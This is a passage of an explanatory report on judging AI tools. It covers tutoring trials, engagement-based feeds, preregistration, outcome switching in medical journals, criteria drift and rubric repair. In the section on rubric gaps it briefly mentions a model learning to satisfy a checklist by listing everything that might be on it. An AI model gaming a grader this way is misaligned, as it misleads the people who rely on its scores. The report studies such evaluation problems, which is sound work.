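Practice scores can rise even when pupils learn less. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 did better on practice problems, but then did worse than other pupils in an exam without it. A version that guided pupils without giving them answers avoided this harm, but did not help them learn more than pupils without AI. The practice scores measured what pupils could do with the tool, much as colonoscopy trials measured how doctors performed with the software switched on.

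*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved students' test results but did not change their activity in the course or their ratings of it. A university that relied on course evaluations would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

When trials take place in different schools, it is harder to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the choice of measure. In *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026), maths teachers in Sierra Leone used Google's AI model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, half of which were taught as usual. Pupils in the AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more on a maths test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th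 percentile to the 60th. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a much smaller gain, of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools. Pupils who had fallen behind in maths had daily sessions with Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy.

The measures explain little of this difference, since both trials used maths tests that the tools' makers had not written. The Sierra Leone test followed the local curriculum, which may have made it more sensitive to recent lessons than the benchmark test in Tennessee. But the settings differed far more:

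- **Teaching:** teachers in Sierra Leone planned each lesson around the AI and had pupils use it in pairs. Pupils in Tennessee could decide whether to ask Khanmigo for help, and the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days.
- **Comparison:** many pupils in Tennessee's comparison group already used other maths software.
- **Pupils:** the Tennessee sessions were for pupils who were behind. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more, and the trend implies a gain of only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below average.

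Chance may also explain some or all of the difference between the two trials. The confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee results.

The unit researchers use to report a result can make it look bigger. Google and Fab AI also describe their gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical pupil there advances by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress where pupils normally learn faster.

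The Tennessee trial also shows how people can choose different numbers from one study. 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but pupils turned to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasised a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. He founded and runs Khan Academy, which had no part in designing or running the trial.

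The 0.14 estimate is for pupils who took part for the whole second year. The lower figures average over everyone assigned to the programme, including those who left it as their maths improved. A school district that has to pay for every pupil needs the lower figures, while a parent whose child will attend all year may care more about the higher one. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the AI tutor, so none of these estimates shows that the tutor helped.

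### Social media: what people click or what they want?

Social media platforms often choose posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely people are to click, like or reply. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives people what they want by comparing the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more posts that were emotional and hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, and said the hostile ones made them feel worse about their opponents.

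The researchers then tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A platform that wanted its users to see opposing views might therefore reject both rankings.

Self-reports deserve more trust here than in the studies of time saved. A civil servant estimating how many minutes Copilot saved has to imagine doing the same work without it, whereas a Twitter user only has to say whether a post was worth seeing, which nobody else is better placed to judge. People may still give the answer they think they should, or enjoy something today and regret the habit later, so a platform would need to ask more than once.

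### What is different about health?

Health researchers often use surrogates because a trial that counted deaths would be too large and too slow, as with colonoscopy. But in Sierra Leone, researchers could measure learning directly with 1,763 pupils and eight weeks of lessons. A software company can usually find out within months whether customers use a new feature. If it counts pull requests instead, the reason is more often convenience than necessity.

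However, short studies can miss slow effects in any field. He and colleagues looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after a change, but code that is hard to maintain may not cause problems for years. None of the tutoring trials lasted long enough to show whether pupils got better qualifications or jobs. Those effects may take as long to appear as the cancers that colonoscopy is meant to prevent.

In medicine, almost everyone would agree that fewer deaths are better. Demirer and colleagues point out that software development, by contrast, has no agreed measure of productivity, so a longer study would not settle whether a tool had succeeded. Researchers would first have to decide whether they wanted more apps, better apps or the same apps with fewer staff.

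Extra output can also do harm in medicine that is harder to reverse than in software. Most of the unwanted apps in Apple's store waste their developers' time and make other apps harder to find. A programmer can usually reverse a bad change, though not always its effects, such as a leak of customers' data. When screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble, the patient may have unnecessary surgery, which cannot be reversed. A health service therefore has more reason to find out whether extra detections help patients before it counts them as a success.

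## What is gained by fixing success criteria before the results are known?

Demirer and colleagues published results for all five of their measures of programmers' output, from the largest gain to the smallest. A company selling an AI coding tool could run the same study and report only the largest gain. If it had publicly named its measure of success beforehand, buyers could see whether it had switched measures. *Preregistration* makes this check possible, because a team deposits a dated plan of its hypotheses, measures and analysis before anyone sees the results.

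### How chance produces a success

Suppose a tool has no effect at all. By the usual convention, a team calls a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests one measure therefore has a 5% chance of a false success. With several independent measures, all of them have to come out negative for the team to avoid one:

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95^k

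Here k is the number of measures. The chance is about 40% with ten measures and 64% with twenty. Real measures usually overlap, which lowers these figures. For example, if patients in one group happen to get quicker appointments, they will probably also get quicker diagnoses.

A team that tests ten measures can bring the overall chance of a false success back to about 5% by requiring each result to be significant at the stricter 0.5% level. But readers can check this only if they know how many measures the team tried. If the team names one primary outcome in advance and judges success by it, the chance of a false success stays at 5%, however many other things the team measures. Some of the significant secondary results in the failed trials that Han and colleagues reviewed were probably due to chance.

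### What else can a machine-learning team adjust?

How a team frames its question can affect the result more than chance does. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data can explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both may publish the first as a success and forget the second.

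The standard way for machine-learning researchers to avoid fooling themselves is to fit models to training data, choose between them on validation data, and use a third set, the test data, once at the end. If the test score is disappointing, they may be tempted to adjust the model and test it again, but the new score is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do on fresh data.

This is one form of *leakage*, in which a model benefits from information it would not have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex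 models were not meaningfully better.

Researchers testing a language model can also choose the prompt. Suppose a team tries 15 prompts on a test of 400 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 74% on average, just by luck. The team can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

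Teams can also choose how to count refusals. If a chatbot gets 72 questions out of 100 right and 8 wrong, and refuses the other 20, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it answered and 72% on all of them. Either figure may be reasonable, depending on whether a refusal leaves the user worse off, but a team that decides after seeing both has an obvious reason to prefer the higher one.

The choice of *baseline*, the existing method that a new one has to beat, can make a system look better without changing its score. In her blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Hofman, notes that researchers may spend more time tuning their own method than its competitors. She thinks this mostly happens without intent to deceive, because people try harder with things they care about.

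Finally, a team that has not set a minimum score in advance can choose one its tool already meets. If the tool turns out to have 87% recall, the team can settle on 85%. To prevent this, *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes checks that an AI product must pass before release, comes with a preregistered plan for its own evaluation.

These choices multiply the possible versions of an experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below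 zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick versions to show that language models anchor as people do, that they don't, or that they do the reverse.

### Do researchers keep to the outcomes they declared?

Medical researchers have declared outcomes in advance for years, but they often report different ones. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the outcomes that the researchers had declared before the trial began, and wrote to the journal whenever the two differed without explanation.

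| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 (87%) | 23 (40%) |

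The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes the trials had declared, but only 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

In its defence, the *New England Journal of Medicine* said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. The journal and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to print every declared outcome, though both had printed undeclared ones. The editors of *Annals* objected that a plan "is not an altar at which to worship" and can turn out to be wrong.

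First plans are often flawed, as the *Annals* editors argued, but CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, lets researchers change their outcomes if they say so and give a reason. COMPare counted every declared change as correct. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and declared both.

COMPare did not examine whether the switches made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies, eight of which examined this and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. All these figures show that declaring an outcome achieves little if nobody compares the declaration with the paper. They are more than a decade old and few of the trials can have involved AI, so they don't measure how often AI researchers switch outcomes today.

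### A plan in two stages

Machine-learning researchers usually can't say at the start which model they will end up using, so Hofman and colleagues divide their preregistration template in two. Before training, researchers state their question, the outcome they will predict, the data they will predict it from, how they will set aside test data, any changes they will make to the data, their metrics (with any thresholds) and their baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record how they trained it and whether they have already seen the test data. They also declare any changes to the first part, so they can revise their plan as they learn from the training data without hiding the revisions.

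Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the template in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression from a survey of US high-school students, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, the doctoral students saw a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could look for missing answers but not for correlations.

The template seems to have changed what some students did. Without it, several might have tried predicting both a category and a number, then kept whichever worked better. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and kept to it, despite later deciding that the most common answer would be better. This example shows a drawback as well as a benefit, because the student's later choice may have been right.

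Other decisions were hard to make in advance. Three students struggled to say how they would fill in missing answers. Some forgot to specify whether they would report a metric for each category or an average across categories, and one had to be reminded to say where they would split a scale of several answers into yes and no. Another student thought the best metric might become clear only after the model was built.

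Hofman and colleagues had six students spend over an hour using a template designed to stop them from going back to the test data in ways that could make their scores misleading. When interviewers then asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six still described doing this. Five of the six saw some value in the template, but Hofman and colleagues had reminded several of them to commit to their choices, and students who filled it in alone might have been vaguer.

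### What the 2026 templates add

Vaccaro's template is for experiments in which AI models replace human participants. Researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and a rule for handling refusals. If an AI model grades the answers, they also register its version and instructions.

Researchers who preregister a study must also disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Without this requirement, a team could try 15 prompts, register the best one and present the final run as a fair test. The team could still lie, but the false statement would be in a dated public record.

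Horton and colleagues see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works. Both have a point. At that price, running all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. A team could run and report them all, but the low price doesn't justify running many versions and reporting only one. Vaccaro's template allows researchers to register a whole range of versions.

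*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluation more broadly. Under its checklist, which is based on a review of 52 papers, evaluators register hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before a run. They also state which results would trigger which actions, such as releasing a model, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. Specifying the actions matters because a team can leave its pass mark unchanged and still release a system that missed it.

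Evaluation Cards is also a working website that gathers published results on 635 benchmarks. The site leaves it to separate registries to record commitments made before a run, but it has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some evaluators may have registered plans that the site didn't pick up, but readers can't use the site alone to check a result against a plan.

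*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for teams that need one as well as a checklist. A team defines success in the first phase, chooses its methods in the second and registers its plan at the end of the third, before collecting data. In its final report, the team explains every departure from the plan.

### A model plan for the melanoma tool

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a mole-checking tool can give patients a quicker answer without missing melanomas. It recruits 10,000 adults whose family doctors have urgently referred them for a suspicious mole, and randomly assigns half to usual care and half to the tool. During the study, a dermatologist checks photographs of every mole the tool classifies as benign before the patient gets the all-clear. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

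| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The share of patients who have skin cancer diagnosed or correctly ruled out within 28 days of referral. An all-clear counts as wrong if doctors find cancer in the same mole within 12 months. |
| Pass mark | The whole 95% confidence interval for the improvement over usual care must lie above 3 percentage points, the smallest gain the service considers worth the cost. |
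| Harm that stops the project | The service stops using the tool as soon as it learns of a tenth melanoma that the tool called benign. |
| Subgroups | The study includes at least 1,000 people with brown or black skin and reports their results separately. Dermatologists go on checking all their all-clears, whatever the overall result. |
| Analysis | Patients count in the group to which chance assigned them. A missing answer counts as no answer within 28 days, and an unreadable photograph as a referral to a dermatologist. The software version stays the same throughout. |
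| Secondary outcomes | Biopsies, dermatologists' hours and costs. The service reports all three, but none can turn a failure into a pass. |
| What happens on failure | The service does not adopt the tool, and publishes the results. A new version needs a new plan and new patients. |

In usual care, about 82% of patients get an answer within 28 days. With 5,000 people in each group, the confidence interval would be the measured gain plus or minus about 1.4 points, so the tool would need a measured gain of about 4.5 points to pass. An inconclusive result counts as a failure. The service could have chosen a more lenient rule, but it has to choose before it knows whom the rule would help.

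Few urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so a tool that called every mole benign could still do very well on the primary outcome. The stopping rule, set at ten missed melanomas, guards against this. If the tool group includes 100 melanomas, a tool that catches 95% of them has about a 3% chance of missing ten or more, while one that catches 85% has about a 94% chance. The service should discuss with patients whether ten is the right number before it registers the plan.

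With 500 people with brown or black skin in each group, the service could measure the change in their 28-day results to within about 5 points. But it would probably see too few melanomas among them to estimate the tool's recall, so the plan's subgroup rule keeps the dermatologist's check.

### What can a plan not do?

Registering a measure in advance doesn't make it a good measure. The maker of the care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have registered medical spending as its target, met its pass mark and reported everything honestly, and the tool would still have passed over sicker Black patients. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Hullman warns against treating preregistration as a mark of good science.

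A vague plan commits a team to very little. If a company registers only that its tool will "improve diagnosis", it can still choose among, say, five metrics, two comparison groups and three dates. That makes 30 possible tests, and if they were independent, a useless tool would have a 79% chance of passing at least one at the 5% significance level. Even precise plans can conflict. COMPare found one trial that had declared three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

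Researchers also need to explore. One of Hofman's six students realised during the interview that the template would not have suited an earlier project because that project had no hypothesis to test. The project had still led to useful findings about how language models behave. People may also change their criteria as they grade a system's outputs, which researchers call *criteria drift*. Preregistration allows for exploration as long as researchers label it and test what they find on new data.

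Teams can plan some changes in advance. Vaccaro suggests rules such as making the questions harder if a pilot shows more than 90% accuracy. A rule like this lets a team respond to results without choosing whichever response suits the team, but it works only for results that someone anticipated.

Preregistration is also less useful where fresh data arrive every day. Hofman and colleagues point out that a company that has over-tuned a model to its test data will probably find out soon after release. That may be soon enough for a shopping website, but a hospital would discover the problem only after using the model on patients.

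### Does preregistration improve AI evaluation?

There is little direct evidence that fixing success criteria in advance helps. Hofman and colleagues' six interviews show how preregistration might help, but they lasted only 90 minutes each and had no comparison group. Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows how much results can vary, but doesn't show whether the template makes published results more reliable. Carro and colleagues illustrated their procedure mostly by applying it to other people's finished studies. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality, but this is the institute's own account.

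AI researchers sometimes preregister their studies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, has a registered plan and a list of departures from it. According to its methods section, the plan was time-stamped before the paper was published online. Whether the plan predates the results matters more to a reader who wants to rule out changes made after the fact.

The indirect evidence comes mainly from psychology. In 2015 a large project repeated published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had found significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro cites later studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results than other research. That would be expected if preregistration prevented false successes. But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, and their results might have been more modest without it.

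AI researchers could test the effect of preregistration more directly than psychologists can. An organiser could give many teams the same data and problem, ask a random half to preregister a plan, and withhold a further set of data from all the teams. The difference between each team's reported score and its score on the withheld data would show how much the team had overstated its performance. If preregistration works, that difference should be smaller among the teams that preregistered.

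## Can criteria be complete before anyone has seen what the system does?

Preregistration can hold a team only to criteria that someone thought to write down. Some researchers argue that the list will always have gaps, because people need criteria to grade a system's outputs but work out what their criteria are by grading.

### Learning the criteria by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues made this argument in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching nine people who build products with language models. The participants checked GPT-3.5 Turbo's output for 100 tweets. The model had been told to pick out up to three well-known names from each tweet, write a sentence about each name, and not extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and looked for automatic checks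 that agreed with their marks.

The participants changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if any name was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns.

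Participants also interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the # character and so suited only the second. A third participant was unsure what the rule should be and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

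Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs, but a study of nine people in one short session can't establish that. The participants worked on a task the researchers supplied, and most started from criteria the tool had proposed minutes earlier. A team that had spent a month on its own product might have settled the question about Nike before running the model. A current model would also make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5, though graders might then notice subtler ones.

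Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare graders to teachers, who often change a marking scheme when they see which errors are common, and to judges, who never finish settling the law. The comparisons are reasonable, but the study didn't follow anyone long enough to see whether their criteria stopped changing.

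A rubric can also develop gaps because a model learns to exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training as new weaknesses appear. One example is a criterion that penalises answers that list too many things. A model can satisfy a checklist by mentioning everything that might be on it, but a team may not think to forbid this until a model does it.

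The argument also has a mathematical version. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, for any fixed list of criteria there is some possible goal that the scores don't track at all. This shows only that no list suits every goal, whereas a team needs a list for just its own goal.

### What the task description leaves out

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a rubric that looks complete until someone compares several attempts at the task. A user asks an AI system to add a column of totals to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric has three criteria.

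| Attempt | Has a column labelled "Total" | Totals are correct | Other sheets unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes a formula in each row | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Works out the same totals and pastes them in as numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Writes formulas, but restyles a heading on another sheet | Pass | Pass | Depends on the grader |

The first two attempts get the same score. But if someone later corrects a sales figure, the formulas will update the totals and the pasted numbers will be wrong. The third attempt shows that the rubric has no rule on whether changing a heading's style counts as changing the sheet.

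Hasanbeig and colleagues describe four defects that a rubric can have:

- **Unfairness:** a criterion demands something that the task does not require.
- **Incompleteness:** no criterion covers a difference that matters, such as formulas against pasted numbers.
- **Non-discrimination:** every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion. This is only a warning sign, because a safety rule that every attempt obeys may still be worth keeping.
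- **Non-checkability:** the evidence doesn't settle whether an output meets the criterion, as with the restyled heading.

They go too far in saying that none of these defects is visible from the rubric alone. An accountant who read the three criteria might well ask whether the totals should be formulas. Comparing attempts can reveal the gap even if nobody thinks to ask that question.

Their tool, RubricCraft, automates the comparison. One AI model attempts the task, and others grade the attempt against a draft rubric, look for the four defects and repair the rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. As a baseline, they had a model write rubrics from only the task description and the original workbook. In 312 of the outputs, fewer than 80% of the cells that needed to change were right. Graders using RubricCraft's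 rubrics passed 29.5% of these wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for graders using the baseline rubrics.

The improvement seems to have come from how the rubrics were first drafted rather than from learning from outputs. The model that drafted RubricCraft's rubrics had more detailed instructions and could see what a reference solution had changed in each workbook. Its drafts were already good before any repair. In a further test on wrong outputs from one model, GPT-6 Astra, graders wrongly passed 32.7% with the unrepaired drafts, 32.1% with the repaired rubrics and 47.3% with the rubrics written from the task alone. Seeing a good answer is probably what helped, and a team can arrange that in advance by doing a few of the tasks itself.

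Repairs had more effect when RubricCraft compared attempts by three different models. It changed 29 of the 259 rubrics, including 20 that had seemed fine when it looked at a single attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four harmful and four neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so it is worth checking the reference solution when several models disagree with it.

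Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made. On the tasks with these 20 repairs, graders passed 61% of the GPT-6 Astra outputs that the benchmark counted as wrong, up from 11% before the repairs. The answer key was wrong about some of those outputs, so the true increase in errors is smaller by an unknown amount. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested these repairs on the same outputs that had prompted them, so it is hard to say how well the repairs would work on new outputs.

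Fixed criteria can also reject good work. In one task, an AI system had to replace hand-typed numbers in a financial workbook with formulas. It replaced a typed-in rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculated the same rate. The benchmark's automatic checker flagged this cell as one of 46 that should have stayed the same, and failed the output.

### Is it learning or lowering the bar?

The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that the original was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model produced. Suppose each output contains three names, each with a 90% chance of being a proper noun. Then 73% of outputs pass if all three must be proper nouns, and 97% pass if two are enough, although the model has not improved.

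Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask whether criteria drift may be a form of *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on other data. They interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. Each person read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each request and added to or revised their criteria. Five language models also wrote and revised criteria in the same two stages.

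Some of the criteria written after seeing answers addressed real faults. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers describe as potentially harmful, and wrote a criterion against both. Other criteria reflected whatever the answers happened to contain. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian, for example, wanted foods to appear in a bulleted list. The criteria from experts, lay people and language models also overlapped more afterwards, often on features that were already in the answers.

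The language models seem to have based their criteria most closely on the answers they had seen. In one scenario, a pupil stuck on an equation needed a hint. A teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the pupil could try the next one. After seeing the answers, a language model added a criterion requiring a step-by-step breakdown of how to continue. If a team lets a model revise a rubric on its own, the model may turn a fault in the outputs into a requirement.

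Nobody in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote criteria twice without seeing answers in between, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The participants also all read the same answers, and they might have come to agree because they learned something true from those answers about what people need. The study did not test whether the earlier or later criteria led to better grading.

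The experts also knew a great deal before they saw any outputs. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein, which the lay people and the language models rarely did. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria first and look for errors and omissions later.

Some criteria that people seem to discover by grading are already available in published advice. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAgent*, built a system that searches the web for expert guidance on a writing task and turns it into criteria. If a user asks for help drafting an academic talk, for example, the criteria may include a compelling opening and a clear takeaway, even though the user mentioned neither. Raters found these criteria less obvious than those a language model produced by itself, but slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from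 1 to 3). Published advice can therefore fill some gaps before anyone runs the system being evaluated, but it won't reveal mistakes that only that system makes.

### How could one tell the difference?

Changing the criteria is easier to defend if the reason would make sense to someone who had never seen the output. It also helps to know whether the change makes the system look better.

| Change after seeing outputs | Effect on scores | Reason that doesn't depend on the output |
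|---|---|---|
| Totals must be formulas | Lower for outputs with pasted numbers | The totals stay correct when someone edits a figure |
| Diet advice must not recommend carb cycling | Lower for answers that recommend it | A dietitian thinks that it could do harm |
| Most names, not all, must be proper nouns | Higher | The study gives none |
| Food advice should include a bulleted list | Higher for answers that already have one | Patients may find it easier to read, which someone could test |

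A change to the criteria that raises the score is suspicious but not necessarily a mistake. Correcting the spreadsheet checker that rejected the link to 0.053 would raise the AI system's score, but the correction would be right because the task asked for formulas.

Researchers could also study the question by randomly dividing graders into three groups and having everyone write criteria twice. Between the two attempts, the first group would grade outputs from one model, the second would grade those from a very different model, and the third would see no outputs. If grading helps people discover what they want, the first two groups should end up with similar lists and accept most of each other's additions. If people anchor on what they see, each of those two groups should write a list that favours the model it graded. The third group would show how much people change their criteria just by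 thinking again.

A simpler check is to have people grade an unchanged item again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system, which the researchers adjusted between rounds to match the scientists' first ratings. The seventh, written by a person, was the same in both rounds, and the scientists didn't know it would return.

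The unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher on average in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the AI system's ideas had gained 0.5 points, nearly all of that gain could have come from more generous marking. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the change in marking, the AI system's apparent improvement disappeared.

The evidence for a general shift in judgement is weak, despite the paper's title claiming that judgement drifts. The confidence interval for the average change runs from 0.12 points lower to 1.01 points higher, so there may have been no shift. There is clearer evidence that individuals were inconsistent. One person's rating of the same idea would have to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person had changed their mind. Some apparent criteria drift may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which grading each output more than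 once would help to reveal.

### Older arguments about open-ended aims

John Dewey argued in *Democracy and Education* (1916) that an aim begins as a rough sketch, and that people find out what it is worth by trying to achieve it. On this view, revising a criterion is a normal part of acting intelligently. But Dewey was describing how people should pursue their own aims, and a buyer or regulator also has to know whether someone else revised their criteria honestly.

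The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why even a careful rule leaves cases undecided. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule could not foresee everything that might turn up, and they had never decided how much peace and quiet they would give up to let children play with such toys. Someone has to make that choice when the toy car arrives, and making it gives the rule a more definite aim. The participants who disagreed about Nike were in much the same position.

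Hart still thought that rules settle some cases in advance. We can tell that a ban on vehicles in a park covers lorries before anyone drives one in. Similarly, a team can say before seeing any outputs that a mole checker must not miss melanomas, or that a diet assistant must not recommend food the user is allergic to.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a more pessimistic argument about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as crime and poverty "wicked", meaning hard to pin down. People can't state such a problem fully before they start trying to solve it. They can't test a solution conclusively, because its consequences keep spreading for years. Nor can they experiment freely, because each attempt changes people's lives.

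Finding names in tweets is not a wicked problem in Rittel and Webber's sense, because a team can run the model on the same 100 tweets as often as it likes without hurting anyone. Choosing which patients should get extra nursing is much closer to one, since a patient who misses out may become seriously ill before the hospital can correct its criteria. Learning by trial is therefore easiest when mistakes do little harm, and a team has more reason to think hard before starting a trial that could hurt people.

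### Draft, pilot, freeze and test

A team doesn't have to choose between fixing its criteria blindly and changing them whenever it likes. Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to write letters that tell patients the result of a mole check. It could go through six steps:

1. **Draft.** Before seeing any letters, doctors and patients write down what a good letter must do and what it must never do, such as give the wrong result.
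2. **Pilot.** They grade 100 letters without knowing who or what wrote them. Some come from this tool, some from other tools and some from hospital staff.
3. **Revise.** They notice that some letters call a mole harmless without saying what changes to look out for, so they add a criterion. They write down a reason for every change.
4. **Freeze.** They fix the criteria, the grading instructions and the pass mark, and deposit a dated copy.
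5. **Test.** They grade new letters that played no part in the pilot.
6. **Log.** They record any later amendment and the reason for it, and still report the result under the frozen criteria.

The pilot answers the objection that people can't know their criteria until they have seen some outputs, because it lets them see some before they settle the criteria. Freezing the criteria stops the team from choosing a definition of success after seeing the final results. Testing on new letters shows whether the criteria work beyond the sample used to develop them.

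Some evidence suggests that criteria revised on one set of outputs can work on another. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had AI models refine rubrics using eight sample responses to each task, then used the rubrics to rank different responses to the same tasks. These rankings agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% more closely than the best rival method's rankings did. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes another system that revises its own rubrics. On 10 held-out families of tasks, coverage of the key points people had identified rose from 72% to 84%. An AI model judged the coverage, but the result suggests that revision can bring a rubric closer to what people care about.

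Rubricon also shows how a pilot can remove a useful criterion. The system uses the five samples from a stronger model and three from a weaker one as a guide to quality, and drops a criterion if the weaker model passes it noticeably more often. This makes sense if the stronger model's answers are better in every way. But if stronger models had a fault of their own, such as needless length, the system might drop the criterion that exposed it. Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model's response is not guaranteed to be better.

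Testing on new data won't reveal that a team has lowered its standards. In the example with three names, the relaxed rule would pass about 97% of new outputs too, because the model would keep making the same mistakes. The team can guard against this by including other systems' work in the pilot, asking someone with no stake in the result to approve the changes, and reporting scores under both the draft and the frozen criteria, here 73% and 97%, so that readers can ask why they differ.

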